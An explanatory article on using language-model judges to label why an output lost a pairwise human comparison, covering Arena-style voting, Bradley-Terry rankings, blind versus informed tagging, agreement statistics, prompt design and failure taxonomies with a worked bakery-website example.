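# Using a language model to label why an output lost a pairwise comparison: failure taxonomies, rubrics and judge reliability

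## What a vote records and what a failure tag adds

A common way to evaluate generative AI is to show a person two outputs for the same prompt, such as two texts, websites, images, videos or programs, and ask which is better. The person's vote records which output lost but not why. Failure tagging is an attempt to supply the reason automatically. A large language model (LLM), called an LLM judge in this role, examines the outputs and attaches one or more labels from a fixed list, such as "illegible text" or "control does not work". Each label is a failure tag, and the list with its definitions is a taxonomy.

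The best-known public website for collecting votes is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. By June 2026 it had gathered more than 82 million votes, according to Arena (2026). The procedure has changed little since *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described it. A visitor types any prompt, two models answer it, and the site shows the answers side by side without the models' names. The visitor votes for one answer or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site then reveals the names, and any vote cast after that does not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

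DesignArena, a similar site for visual and interactive work, runs a small tournament instead. According to its *Methodology*, four models receive the same prompt and are first compared in two pairs. The two winners are then compared with each other, as are the two losers, and a fifth comparison breaks the remaining tie. Each comparison yields one vote.

Both sites ask for a choice rather than a score. Chiang and colleagues explain that a site cannot hold a large crowd of strangers to one consistent grading standard, but anyone can pick the better of two answers. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), a study of how people judge generated app screens, adds that comparing takes less mental effort than rating and can bring out preferences that people find hard to put into words. But this also makes it difficult to learn the reasons for votes later, since some voters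 may never have had a reason they could state.

### From votes to a ranking

Arena and DesignArena both turn votes into rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every competitor a single number, its coefficient. If model A has coefficient a and model B has coefficient b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If the two coefficients are equal, each side has a 50% chance of winning, and A's chance approaches 100% as its lead grows. To fit the model, a program searches for the coefficients that make the recorded votes most probable. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil describe this as an ordinary logistic regression and call the conversion into chess-style scores purely cosmetic. DesignArena's conversion is Rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength), where a model's strength is e raised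 to its coefficient. A 100-point lead means a strength ratio of 10^(100/400) ≈ 1.78 and an expected win rate of 1.78 / (1.78 + 1) ≈ 64%.

The stronger model in that pair still loses 36 times in 100, and the calculation does not include the reasons. When LMArena published its ranking code in December 2025, the introductory example built a complete leaderboard from three columns: the first model, the second model and the winner. An extension of the code accepts more variables, which the company uses to adjust for style.

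Arena used the same technique in May 2026 to correct two biases in votes from one part of the site, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Voters there favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns of the conversation. So some outputs lose partly because of their position on the screen, and no failure tag would accurately describe that part of the loss.

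Arena also publishes finer breakdowns by type of prompt. For website building, it sorts requests into seven categories, including games, simulations, and brand and marketing sites. A developer can learn from this whether a model does worse on marketing sites than on games, but not what goes wrong on the marketing sites.

The "both are bad" button comes closest to recording a defect. LMArena's *WebDev Arena* (2025), an analysis of votes on generated web apps, found that 18% of votes were "both are bad" and 7.8% were ordinary ties. Among the failures, the analysts found apps that relied on missing software libraries or would not compile, and they concluded that classifying errors better would make such cases easier to interpret. Ordinary ties are even harder to interpret. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ties are more frequent on very easy prompts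 and on highly objective ones, so a tie doesn't necessarily mean that the two models are equally able, let alone that their outputs have the same faults.

### Getting the reasons

One way to find out why an output lost is to ask the voters. *Multi-Agent Synergy-Driven Iterative Visual Narrative Synthesis* (2025), a project on generating slide decks, had professionals compare two decks on content, coherence and design. They explained each preference in one to three sentences and picked up to three tags from a prepared list.

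*DesignPref* (2025) asked 13 designers to explain votes they had already cast on pairs of interface designs. Each designer saw their earlier choices on 106 closely contested pairs and wrote a short rationale for each pair, 1,378 in all. This took each designer about three hours, or a little under two minutes per rationale. At that pace, explaining Arena's 82 million votes would take more than two million hours.

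Large collections of votes usually come without reasons. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,858 pairs of websites from Arena's coding section. Each record contains the user's prompt, both finished websites, a log of how each model built its site, and the vote. Because the records don't include the voter's reasons, developers use an LLM judge to infer from these materials why a site lost.

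*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) distinguishes two tasks for an LLM judge. In direct assessment, the judge scores one output. In pairwise comparison, it receives an instruction and two outputs and selects one as its verdict. A developer may also supply a rubric, a set of written criteria for the judge to check, such as accuracy or clarity. To tag a loss, the judge must select an output and also name what is wrong with the other one.

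In October 2026, Arena began using a judge of this sort for the narrow task of deciding whether an AI agent's computer command had failed because of the agent's own mistake. The simple rules used before had sometimes flagged correct tests and empty searches as failures, and had missed errors hidden by the output. The new judge assesses what the command was for, what happened and what caused any error. Its label means that a fault is present, and involves no rival output or voter. Explaining a lost comparison is harder because it involves both.

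### Two bakery websites

In a hypothetical comparison, a user asks for a bakery website, and two models each build one. The losing site has pale beige text on a cream background, which is hard to read from the first screen onwards. Further down the page, its "Order now" button does nothing when clicked. The winning site has dark, legible text and an order button. The voter looks only at the first screen of each site and clicks nothing before voting.

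An LLM judge examines the losing site and returns two tags, "low-contrast text" and "dead button". A reader could take either tag to mean that the losing site has the defect, that it is worse than the winner in that respect, or that the defect influenced the voter's choice. The two defects differ in which of these claims are true.

| Defect in the losing site | Is it present? | Is the loser worse than the winner here? | Did it move the voter? |
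|---|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | Yes | Yes | Possibly: the voter saw it |
| Dead order button | Yes | Only if the winner's button works | No: the voter never reached it |

Each claim needs its own evidence. Someone has to click the button to establish that it doesn't work, and click the winning site's button as well to establish that the losing site is worse in this respect. Clicking can't show why the voter chose the other site. That requires information about the voter, such as which parts of the sites they saw, what they said afterwards (though people can misreport their own reasons), or how they would have voted had the button worked. The voter did see the pale text, but it is only a possible reason for the vote, because they may have chosen the other site for its photograph of a loaf.

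A later claim can be true even when the one before it is false. Suppose a second voter clicks the order button only on the losing site, finds that it doesn't work, and votes for the other site, whose button is also broken. The defect influenced this vote even though the losing site was no worse than the winner in this respect.

In real comparisons, too, the winning output can be worse in some respect. Chi and colleagues point out that an application can be visually preferable and functionally broken. They kept only comparisons in which the user had spent between 60 seconds and 10 minutes with the websites, which makes a one-glance vote like the one in the bakery example less likely but does not show which buttons the user pressed. *JudgeProfile* (2026) includes a pair of text answers from Arena's data that 21 LLM judges rated on several attributes. The answer the human preferred did not score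 higher on every attribute. The fact that an output lost therefore does not imply that it was worse on any particular attribute.

Factual errors are the best-documented defect that voters can miss. In July 2026 Arena reported an audit of roughly 130,000 comparisons of text answers. Software split each answer into checkable statements, and search agents estimated the probability that each was true. Models that voters preferred were only slightly more factual, and Arena called the two measures "largely orthogonal", meaning that one gives little information about the other. Arena's explanation is that checking facts is slow, so a long answer can look thorough and win the vote despite containing errors. The audit is good evidence that answers contain falsehoods and that one answer often has more of them than its rival. The finding about votes is weaker because the correlation is between whole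 models' scores, so it cannot show whether a false statement made a model lose any particular vote.

A tag can describe a defect in one output, a difference between the two, or the voter's reason for preferring one, and tag lists seldom keep these meanings apart. The slide-deck project offered "B lacks logical flow", which describes a defect in one deck, alongside "Clearer transitions in A", which compares the two. The project then asked people to pick the tags that best described the reasons for their preference. Mixing these meanings may do little harm when people report on their own choices, but an LLM judge given the same list has no access to the voter's reasons, and its tag will look exactly like the voter's.

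### Blind and informed tagging

Whoever sets up the judge must also decide whether to tell it the result. In informed tagging, the judge learns which output lost before it assigns tags. In blind tagging, it does not. (DesignArena speaks of a "blind vote" in another sense, that the voter cannot see the models' names.)

Informed tagging suits the task of explaining a loss, and a person's rejection of the bakery site is evidence that the site deserves a close look. But knowing the result also gives the judge a conclusion to justify. Told that the site lost, the judge may search the page, find the dead button, correctly consider it the most serious fault, and give it as the reason for the loss, even though the voter rejected the site for a different reason. *DesignPref*'s designers were in a partly similar position because they could see their earlier choices as they wrote, but they were explaining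 their own decisions.

A blind judge tags both bakery sites without knowing the outcome, and an analyst then compares the two sets of tags. If only one site receives "dead button", and the tags are accurate, that site is worse in this respect. The analyst can also test blind tags against the votes by checking whether outputs with a given tag lose more often than their rivals. This check means much less for informed tags, because the judge knew which outputs had lost and may have given them more tags for that reason alone. Even a strong association between blind tags and losses would not show that a defect influenced the voters, since sites with dead buttons may also tend to be ugly.

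### Agreement beyond chance

Whichever way the judge works, someone has to check its tags, usually by giving the same outputs to a second rater, human or machine, and counting how often the two agree. The raw percentage flatters them when a tag is rare or very common. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two raters, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

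A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters check 100 losing outputs for the tag "low-contrast text".

| | Rater 2 applies the tag | Rater 2 does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 applies the tag | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Rater 1 does not | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 60 = 80 outputs, or 80%. Each applies the tag to 30% of the outputs. If they applied it at random at that rate, they would both apply it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time and both withhold it 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so they would agree 58% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52. Correcting for chance matters because a useless rater can score well on raw agreement. If Rater 2 never applied the tag, the two would still agree on 70% of the outputs, but kappa would be 0.

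*Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives a real example, although it involves no pairwise comparison. An LLM judge sorted a language model's wrong answers into three types: loss of coherence, failure to retrieve information, and other. One of the paper's authors then labelled 50 of the same cases and agreed with the judge on 39 (78%), for a kappa of 0.633. Kappa is higher than in the invented example, despite slightly lower raw agreement, because chance agreement in the paper was only about 40%. This is a modest check, with 50 cases and a single annotator from the research team, but it is the right kind, and many taxonomies would need one for every tag.

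Kappa measures whether raters agree, and raters can agree on a wrong answer. Two judges that see only a screenshot of the losing bakery site's first screen would agree perfectly that it has no dead button, and they would be wrong. If they clicked through the whole page, both would find the button. Asked why the site lost, both might then name it, but their agreement would not be evidence that the voter ever saw it.

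## How the judge is prompted to tag a loss

A tagging prompt gives the judge material to examine, a list of failure tags with definitions, and a format for the answer. Each of these affects what a tag can mean. In the bakery example, a judge that receives only screenshots has no sound basis for the tag "dead button". If the prompt requires an explanation for the loss, the judge will produce one even if the voter had no clear reason.

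### What the judge sees

The judge usually needs to see the user's request, because many failures are failures to do what the user asked. In *WORLDJEN*, a benchmark for generated video, Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026) withhold the request from their LLM judge. Instead, a language model turns the request into ten questions for each aspect of quality, and the judge answers them. People can then see exactly what the judge checks, but the judge can't check a requirement that the questions leave out.

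The judge needs to see both outputs if a tag is to mean that the loser was worse. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026), a system that predicts people's votes on generated code, also gives the judge error messages, screenshots and other results of running the two programs, where these exist.

The developer has to decide whether to include the vote in the judge's prompt. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses blind tagging, in which the judge reads two conversations without being told which is worse. It has to identify the worse conversation, the turn that contains the flaw and which of seven failure types the flaw belongs to.

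*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) includes an informed prompt, which names the preferred response and asks for two to six criteria that this response satisfies "strictly more" than the other. The model gives each criterion one of 11 labels, such as correctness, coverage or style, and explains how it accounts for the preference. This is close to failure tagging, except that the criteria describe the winner's advantages. Naming the preferred response keeps the model from explaining the wrong result. But the model has to find at least two reasons even when the vote was nearly arbitrary, and knowing the result may influence what it finds.

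*OpenRubrics* (2025) and *CDRRM* (2026) add a check: after inferring criteria from known preferences, they have a model judge the same outputs again using those criteria, and keep the criteria only if the model's choice matches the recorded preference. This removes criteria that favour the wrong output, but it doesn't show why anyone voted as they did. For example, if the order button works on the winning bakery site but not on the losing one, the criterion "the order button works" would pass the check even if the voter never clicked either button.

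### Judging outputs separately or together

In *ToolFailBench* (2026), which classifies the ways language models misuse software tools, judges examine one response at a time. This suits a tag that means only that a defect is present. The developer can also reuse the tag whenever the same output appears in another comparison.

Matters of degree are harder to judge in isolation. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), LLM judges rated the same response ten times, and at least one in five ratings differed from the most common rating. Judges also often gave the better and the worse response the same score. These ratings were of overall quality, so the result is more worrying for a vague tag such as "weak layout" than for a specific one such as "dead button".

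A developer can choose, for each tag, whether the judge assesses each output alone or compares the two. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, assesses each report alone on whether it responds to the request. It compares reports on reasoning, synthesis and most aspects of readability, and uses both methods for evidence. For websites, a judge could test each site's buttons separately and compare the two sites on visual appeal.

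*SCAN* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares answers to choose the criteria, then scores each answer separately. Several language models first write auxiliary answers to the same prompt. The judge compares these answers, turns their differences into criteria, and gives each criterion a weight, with the weights adding up to 100. It then scores the answer under evaluation, using an already assessed baseline answer for reference. This takes less computation than comparing every pair of models, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models.

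With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, simple scoring was 56.9% accurate. Accuracy was 61.3% when the judge wrote criteria without comparing answers, 59.7% when it compared auxiliary answers from a single model, and 64.7% when those answers came from different models. Adding the baseline answer raised accuracy to 69.6%. Comparing answers improved on writing criteria without a comparison only when the auxiliary answers were varied enough.

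This method prevents anyone from tailoring the tagging criteria to a known result, but it can miss an unusual defect. If the order button works on every auxiliary bakery site, comparing those sites gives the judge no reason to check the button on the sites being judged.

Comparing answers can also keep trivial points of style out of the criteria. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tested judges on pairs in which the better answer was always concise and the worse one was sometimes longer or more elaborately formatted. Accuracy generally fell when the worse answer was longer or more elaborate, but it fell less when the method compared alternative responses while developing its criteria.

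### Comparing one criterion at a time

CriterAlign carries comparison through to the verdict. It handles each pair of programs in five steps:

1. An LLM reads the request, both programs and the results of running them, and writes 16 to 20 criteria on which the programs might differ.
2. For each criterion, the judge answers A, B, tie or insufficient evidence.
3. Where the answer is a tie, an LLM proposes up to two narrower criteria. It discards any that repeat or contradict existing ones, and the judge compares the programs on the rest.
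4. The judge repeats the comparisons with the programs in the opposite order. The system drops every criterion on which the judge no longer gives the equivalent answer.
5. A final judge reads the remaining results and chooses A, B or a tie. It doesn't simply count them, so one serious bug can outweigh several small advantages.

The LLMs that write criteria, compare programs and make the final choice also receive written guidance about human preferences. Li and colleagues produced this guidance from a fifth of their data. For each comparison, an LLM judge chose a winner and explained its choice. Another model was given the person's votes, overall and on aspects such as correctness and interface design, and wrote down the person's likely reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then summarised the recurring differences between the two sets of explanations. For example, people give more weight than the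 LLM judge to visual results and less to the structure of the code. When the judge assesses a new pair, it isn't given the person's votes.

The test used the other 3,785 comparisons, with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge. The human votes were 45.0% for A, 43.4% for B and 11.6% for a tie, so a judge that always answered A would have matched the human vote 45% of the time.

| Version of the judge | Agreement with the vote |
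|---|---|
| One overall question, no separate criteria | 60.4% |
| Criteria checked on each program separately | 55.0% |
| Criteria used to compare the programs | 61.8% |
| … plus narrower criteria for ties | 62.2% |
| … plus general guidance | 63.6% |
| … plus removal of order-dependent results | 64.6% |
| … plus guidance for each type of task | 66.3% |

Checking each program separately against the criteria was worse than using no criteria. The largest single gain came from comparing the programs with each other instead. Adding a final judge to the separate checks gave at most 53.3%, so the final judge does not explain this gain.

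The guidance was at least as important as the criteria. When Li and colleagues gave it to the judge that answered one overall question, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 64.4%, compared with 62.2% for the criterion-based system without guidance. The model-written accounts of voters' reasoning evidently contained useful information about what people generally prefer, though nobody checked whether any individual account was right.

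Removing order-dependent results added only one percentage point, but it matters more for tagging. Before filtering, 44.4% of the criterion-level results favoured the first program and 31.5% favoured the second. Afterwards, the shares were 40.3% and 42.0%. A developer who turned the unfiltered results into failure tags would have given the second program many more of them, partly because of its position.

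The full system also improved two other judges. On a separate set of web development votes, it raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.7%. All these figures measure how often the judge predicted the vote, not whether its reasons matched the voter's.

### Flaws that both outputs share

Inbasekar and colleagues give their human raters the rule "Symmetric artifacts cancel." If both videos flicker, for example, raters should ignore the flicker and judge what differs.

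A tagging prompt needs a similar rule because a judge looking for faults in the losing video will find the flicker, and an informed judge may give it as the reason for the loss even though the winner flickers too. If most models produce flickering videos, "flicker" could become the most common explanation for losing even though it decides very few comparisons. *Prosa* (2026), an evaluation of 16 language models on Portuguese-language chats, removes criteria that every model passes or every model fails, since these can't distinguish between models.

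The rule should apply only when the flaw is about equally bad in both outputs. If one video flickers occasionally and the other throughout, the difference is worth tagging. Marking a flaw as shared is better than deleting it, because the developer may still want to fix it and it may have influenced the vote. The second bakery voter, for example, clicked only one of two broken buttons.

### One tag or several

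*RankJudge* has the judge pick exactly one failure type, such as self-contradiction, evasion or unnecessary refusal. This works because each pair in the benchmark has one conversation with a single planted flaw and another meant to have no clear flaws. Ordinary losing outputs can have several faults, and the bakery site has at least two. A judge limited to one tag has to choose among them, so its answer is partly a guess about which fault mattered most to the voter.

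A single tag per loss is easy to count, but the totals can mislead. In *RankJudge*, weaker judges tended to overuse one category rather than spread their mistakes across the list. A developer who saw only the totals might conclude that the models had one dominant weakness.

A judge may also be unsure which of two tags fits a single fault. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares asking raters for one option with asking for every option they consider reasonable. When the instructions allow more than one reasonable answer, asking for only one captures less information. But a prompt that accepts several tags should make clear whether they mark separate faults or are alternative names for the same one. Otherwise a pale "Order now" label tagged as both "low-contrast text" and "poor colour choice" would appear to have two defects.

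Allowing several tags also gives the judge more chances to report faults that aren't there. Developers can limit the number of tags, as the slide-deck project did by letting people choose up to three, or require evidence for each one.

### Evidence and the option not to tag

When a judge cites evidence for a tag, such as a quotation from the page, a line of code or an entry in a click log, someone can check the tag without repeating the whole assessment. *ToolFailBench* gives its two judges the same definitions of failure, but one prompt adds a decision tree and the other asks the judge to attribute its answer to evidence. The different prompts make it less likely that the judges agree only because they received the same instructions.

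Li and colleagues also tell their judge to cite specific evidence from the code or its results, but they did not measure how much this helps. Their worked example suggests that it isn't enough to prevent mistakes. The user asked for a C++ program that draws the Rule 30 cellular automaton, and one criterion was whether the user could change the size of the pattern while the program was running. Neither program allowed this, but the judge preferred program B with high confidence because B seemed easier to extend. The prompt may have encouraged the mistake, since it told the judge to pick the better program even when both were flawed.

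The example also omits a more serious fault. Program A, as printed in the paper, gets three of Rule 30's eight cases wrong, so it draws a single diagonal line instead of a widening triangle. CriterAlign chose B, which has the correct rule, but the paper attributes the choice to B's colours, fixed-width display and treatment of the grid's edges. None of the five criteria listed for the case identifies the faulty rule. A failure tag based on this explanation would have led the developer to fix something other than the rule.

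The judge also needs to be able to answer "none" when it checked and found no relevant defect, and "unclear" when it couldn't check. CriterAlign similarly has separate answers for ties and insufficient evidence. Without "unclear", a judge that has only screenshots must either guess that a button is broken or imply that it works by answering "none".

The judge needs a "none" option because some losses have no stable reason. Inbasekar and colleagues gave their human raters no tie option and told them to choose "slightly better" even when two videos were essentially tied. About 30% of the 2,696 votes were "slightly better." One rater judged all 750 pairs twice and reversed 77 choices. An informed judge that must tag every loss will find a fault even where the same rater might have voted the other way on another day.

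A cautious judge can overuse the "none" and "unclear" options, so the developer should count how often each judge chooses them and have people check a sample of those answers.

### Evidence before or after the verdict

A language model writes its answer in order, so an explanation that follows the verdict can't have helped to produce it, though a model that reasons before answering may already have considered the evidence. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends having the judge analyse and score each response before naming a winner. Li and colleagues instead put the judgment before the rationale.

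Some evidence favours asking the judge to explain first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained themselves before giving a verdict with judges that gave only a verdict. Removing the explanation generally made judgments worse on the easier set of questions. On the harder set, weaker models often did much worse without it, while a few of the strongest were unaffected or slightly better. The comparison didn't include judges that explained themselves after the verdict, so it doesn't show whether the order matters.

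Inbasekar and colleagues don't ask the judge for step-by-step reasoning because they are concerned about length bias, and they use its short justifications only for later checks. For tagging, a reasonable compromise is to ask for a short piece of evidence before each tag and leave any overall verdict until last. A stricter system would save the evidence before asking for the verdict, so that the judge couldn't change the evidence to fit.

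### Two prompts for the bakery sites

A blind prompt for the bakery comparison could look like this, with the losing site as A:

```
Request: "Build a website for my bakery."
Material for sites A and B: code, screenshots, click log.

Tags:
- low-contrast text: text is hard to read on its background
- dead button: a button does nothing when clicked

For each tag, the judge is prompted to quote the relevant evidence from A and from B, then mark the defect as present, absent or unclear in each site. It then says which site is worse, answering "A", "B", "neither" or "unclear". If both sites have the defect equally, it answers "neither".

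Answer "unclear" if the material does not settle the point.
Do not choose an overall winner.
```

Suppose that the click log covers the order button on A but not the one on B. A good answer would be:

```
[
  {"tag": "low-contrast text",
   "evidence_A": "pale beige text on cream, first screen",
   "evidence_B": "dark, legible text, first screen",
   "A": "present", "B": "absent", "worse": "A"},

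  {"tag": "dead button",
   "evidence_A": "log: clicked 'Order now', nothing changed",
   "evidence_B": "log: no click on the order button",
   "A": "present", "B": "unclear", "worse": "unclear"}
]
```

The informed prompt uses the same request, material and tag definitions, but replaces the remaining instructions:

```
A person compared the sites and voted for B.

The judge is prompted to list each tag on which site A is worse than site B. It must quote evidence from both sites before giving a tag, and must leave out defects that both sites have equally. If no tag qualifies, it answers "none". It lists separately any tag that it could not compare.

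For each tag, does the material show that the voter
noticed the defect? Answer yes, no or unclear.
```

The answer is shorter:

```
{
  "tags": [
    {"evidence_A": "pale beige text on cream, first screen",
     "evidence_B": "dark, legible text, first screen",
     "tag": "low-contrast text",
     "voter_noticed": "unclear"}
  ],
  "could_not_compare": ["dead button"]
}
```

The blind answer records the condition of both sites, including any faults in the winner, so its tags can be tested against the votes. It takes more work to produce and doesn't explain the vote. The informed answer focuses on the loss but omits every way B was worse. The "voter_noticed" field exists because the judge is told how the person voted but not what they noticed. Without that field, a developer could easily read "low-contrast text" as the voter's own reason.

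## How failure taxonomies are designed

The prompts for the bakery sites gave the judge only two tags. If the voter chose the winning site for its photograph of a loaf, neither tag describes the reason, and an informed judge will probably attribute the loss to the pale text instead. The choice of tags therefore limits the possible explanations before the judge sees either site.

Developers write failure taxonomies in two main ways. Experts can draw up the tags and revise them against examples, or a language model can describe the problem in each output in its own words and then sort the descriptions into types. Both start from faults in outputs, whereas some other methods start from votes and look for features that winners or losers share.

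### Typed errors in translation

Experts were writing lists of error types long before LLM judges existed. Clients who buy translations often can't read them, so the industry needed a way to check quality that didn't depend on one reviewer's taste. *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)* (Lommel, Uszkoreit and Burchardt, 2014) describes two early lists, a general one with 25 error types and one for car service manuals with seven. Reviewers marked each error, gave it a severity and calculated a score. Misspelling "receive" counted for less than leaving "not" out of a critical instruction. But companies kept changing the lists to suit their own work, so a translation that scored 99% under one version might score 93% under another.

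MQM replaced the single list with a shared vocabulary of 114 issue types, from which each project selects the ones it needs. The types form a hierarchy in which "mistranslation" and "omission", for example, are both kinds of accuracy error. A reviewer can use "accuracy" itself for an error that neither covers. Lommel and colleagues advise projects to keep their selection as simple as the task allows, partly because people find fine-grained categories harder to tell apart.

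*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted MQM to machine translation. Professional translators highlighted each error, chose a category and marked the error as major, minor or neutral. A major error could mislead the reader or appeared in a prominent place. A minor one was noticeable but didn't change the meaning. The translators used "neutral" for their own preferences. The penalty was 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, 0.1 for minor punctuation errors and 0 for neutral ones. WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems, has since adopted this kind of annotation, according to *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025).

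Weighting errors by severity changed the results substantially. In translations from English to German, punctuation accounted for 20.3% of all errors, second only to mistranslation, but it contributed 1.6% of the penalty points for machine translations. A developer who relied on unweighted counts would have spent too much time on punctuation.

WMT's original ratings put one human translation, a deliberately free paraphrase, last of ten, but the translators' error marks under MQM put it third, ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suggest that raters are less likely to mark down a translation for being free if they have to point to an actual error. But a separate group of professional translators, who gave simple scores from 0 to 6, also ranked the paraphrase third, so the raters' expertise may have mattered more than the list of error types.

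Under MQM, evaluators judge a translation against a specification. If the client doesn't care about style, awkward style isn't an error. Voters on a site such as Arena have no specification, so their votes could depend on preferences that carry no penalty under MQM. A taxonomy for explaining votes therefore needs to cover matters of taste as well as errors.

### An expert list for generated websites

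The most detailed example for interactive websites is *VideoVIBE* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can identify faults in generated websites from screen recordings and source code. Domain experts first collected recurring errors in web generation and inspected sample applications. They then arranged the failures into four dimensions, 12 subdimensions and 30 specific failure modes.

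| Dimension | Subdimensions | Example of a failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic and logical consistency | Content coherence, workflow validity, state integrity | State carryover failure: the user's choices or inputs don't reach later steps |
| Visual and motion fidelity | Motion quality, theme and legibility, visual hierarchy | Text color contrast failure: text is hard to read on its background |
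| Structural and temporal coherence | Layout integrity, state transition, navigation mapping | Wrong interaction target: a control triggers the wrong page or function |
| Functional executability | Feature execution, runtime stability, rendering availability | Non-functional interactive control: a control looks usable but has no meaningful effect |

Both faults in the losing bakery site have a place here.

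To collect examples, Xu and colleagues had seven models generate 700 websites from a shared set of prompts. People operated the sites and recorded their screens. A model flagged possible faults in the recordings, and 17 trained annotators with master's or doctoral backgrounds checked them against the full recording and the source code. The annotators kept a fault only if it was observable, reproducible and a clear match for one failure mode. This left 6,338 failures. Several annotators also reviewed each benchmark question drawn from these failures, and experts settled disagreements that the annotators couldn't resolve through discussion.

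These checks make the individual labels more trustworthy, but they also remove the awkward cases, so the collection can't show how often a fault fits two labels or none. A developer would want to know that before adopting the list. In their account of quality control, Xu and colleagues don't report how often annotators agreed before discussing a case. Annotators may also have missed faults that the model didn't flag.

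Failures of motion quality and visual hierarchy were the most common, followed by content coherence, feature execution and state transition. A motion failure might be a missing animation or one that moves in the wrong direction. A visual hierarchy failure might be a page whose most important information doesn't stand out. The study involved no votes, so these counts show which faults are common in generated websites, but not which ones make a website lose a comparison.

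The benchmark turns a selection of the failures into 1,752 multiple-choice questions. Each question names one dimension and offers a few failure modes, and the model chooses the one that best fits the recording and code. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the 13 models tested, averaging 64.5% across the 12 subdimensions. The published examples have three options each, and guessing on such questions would score about 33%. Tagging a new website is harder, because the judge must find the fault and choose from the whole list of failure modes. However, none of the 13 models was among the strongest available by late 2026.

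Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90% on feature execution but 43% on visual hierarchy. Part of this gap may come from the list of failure modes. Feature execution contains only one, so a model that chose it whenever it was offered would score 100% there. Visual hierarchy contains four, including "low visual fidelity" and "generic template-like layout", which depend more on taste.

Xu and colleagues raised the average to 71.7% with V2Lens. After Gemini gives a first answer, other model calls search the code, examine individual frames and look for evidence that favours a different answer. V2Lens changes the answer only if the evidence is strong enough and an independent reviewer model agrees. This took 101 seconds per question instead of 30. Without the tools for gathering evidence, the score fell to 61.6%, lower than that of Gemini alone, so having several models discuss a case did not help when they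 could not examine it.

### A tag list for comparisons

The slide-deck project, *Multi-Agent Synergy-Driven Iterative Visual Narrative Synthesis*, developed its tags for pairwise comparisons by analysing common problems in generated presentations and revising the list over several rounds. Five professionals with experience of making presentations practised on 12 pairs, discussed their disagreements and then completed a pilot of 20 more. The final dataset has 2,000 pairs, each judged by three people.

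Raters agreed closely on which deck they preferred, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78 (a chance-corrected measure of agreement among more than two raters). This figure doesn't measure whether they agreed on the reasons. If all three raters preferred deck A but each gave a different reason, agreement on the preference would still be perfect. The tags therefore remain largely untested, even though people chose them to explain their own preferences.

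### Letting a model propose the types

An expert list contains only the faults that its writers anticipated or came across. Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, start without a list and let an LLM build one:

1. An automatic measure selects the outputs that scored badly.
2. For each one, the LLM reads the task, the correct answer and the generated answer. It identifies the single most important visible issue and summarises it in one or two sentences.
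3. The LLM compares this summary with the issue types found so far. If one fits, the program adds 1 to its count.
4. If none fits, the LLM writes a name and short description for a new type, and its count starts at 1.

The final report lists the types with their counts. Because the list grows as the LLM works, the order of the outputs could affect which types it creates.

Chirkova and colleagues tested the method on 297 faulty outputs from 12 datasets, covering tasks such as translation, school mathematics, question answering and rewriting toxic sentences politely. They wrote down the main issue in each output themselves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged whether the LLM being tested had identified the same issue. The strongest LLMs, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-32B, identified it in 66.3% and 68.7% of cases respectively.

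GPT-4o's average rate of matching human explanations is better than it sounds, because people often disagree with each other too. When two people independently described the issue in the same 100 outputs, Claude judged that their descriptions matched only 57% of the time. Some of those mismatches were different descriptions of the same problem. For example, one person wrote that a response was incomplete, and the other wrote that generation had stopped too early. GPT-4o's match rate also varied widely by task. It was 94% for turning pizza orders into a structured format, but only 19% for answering lifestyle questions from web forums.

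Sorting the issues into types was less successful. Chirkova and colleagues measured this with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they match no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.73 on artificial data, where each issue was a rewording of a known type, but 0.14 on the real outputs. One person annotated each real output, and another person might also have grouped the issues differently.

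Their example for toxic sentences shows how this affects the counts. GPT-4o put 12 outputs under "Inadequate Toxicity Mitigation", while the human annotator put seven under "Sentence not detoxified". GPT-4o counted two refusals to do the task, and the annotator counted six. A developer would see the refusals in either report, but only the annotator's would make them look like a priority.

Chirkova and colleagues also used the reports to improve three simple systems, revising each one twice. On questions about dates, accuracy rose from 4% to 62%. The largest group in the first report was 29 correct answers that the scoring program had marked wrong because the model had written "(A) 10/15/1924" instead of "(A)". Accuracy on a word-sorting task rose from 0% to 86%, mostly after they allowed longer answers and specified the format. Accuracy on a film recommendation task rose only two points from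 its initial 78%.

These gains came partly from starting with very basic systems, and the case study doesn't show whether a developer could have done as well by reading a few dozen failures. The date example is still a good reason to start without a list, because a taxonomy of model errors would probably have had no tag for a mistake in the scoring program.

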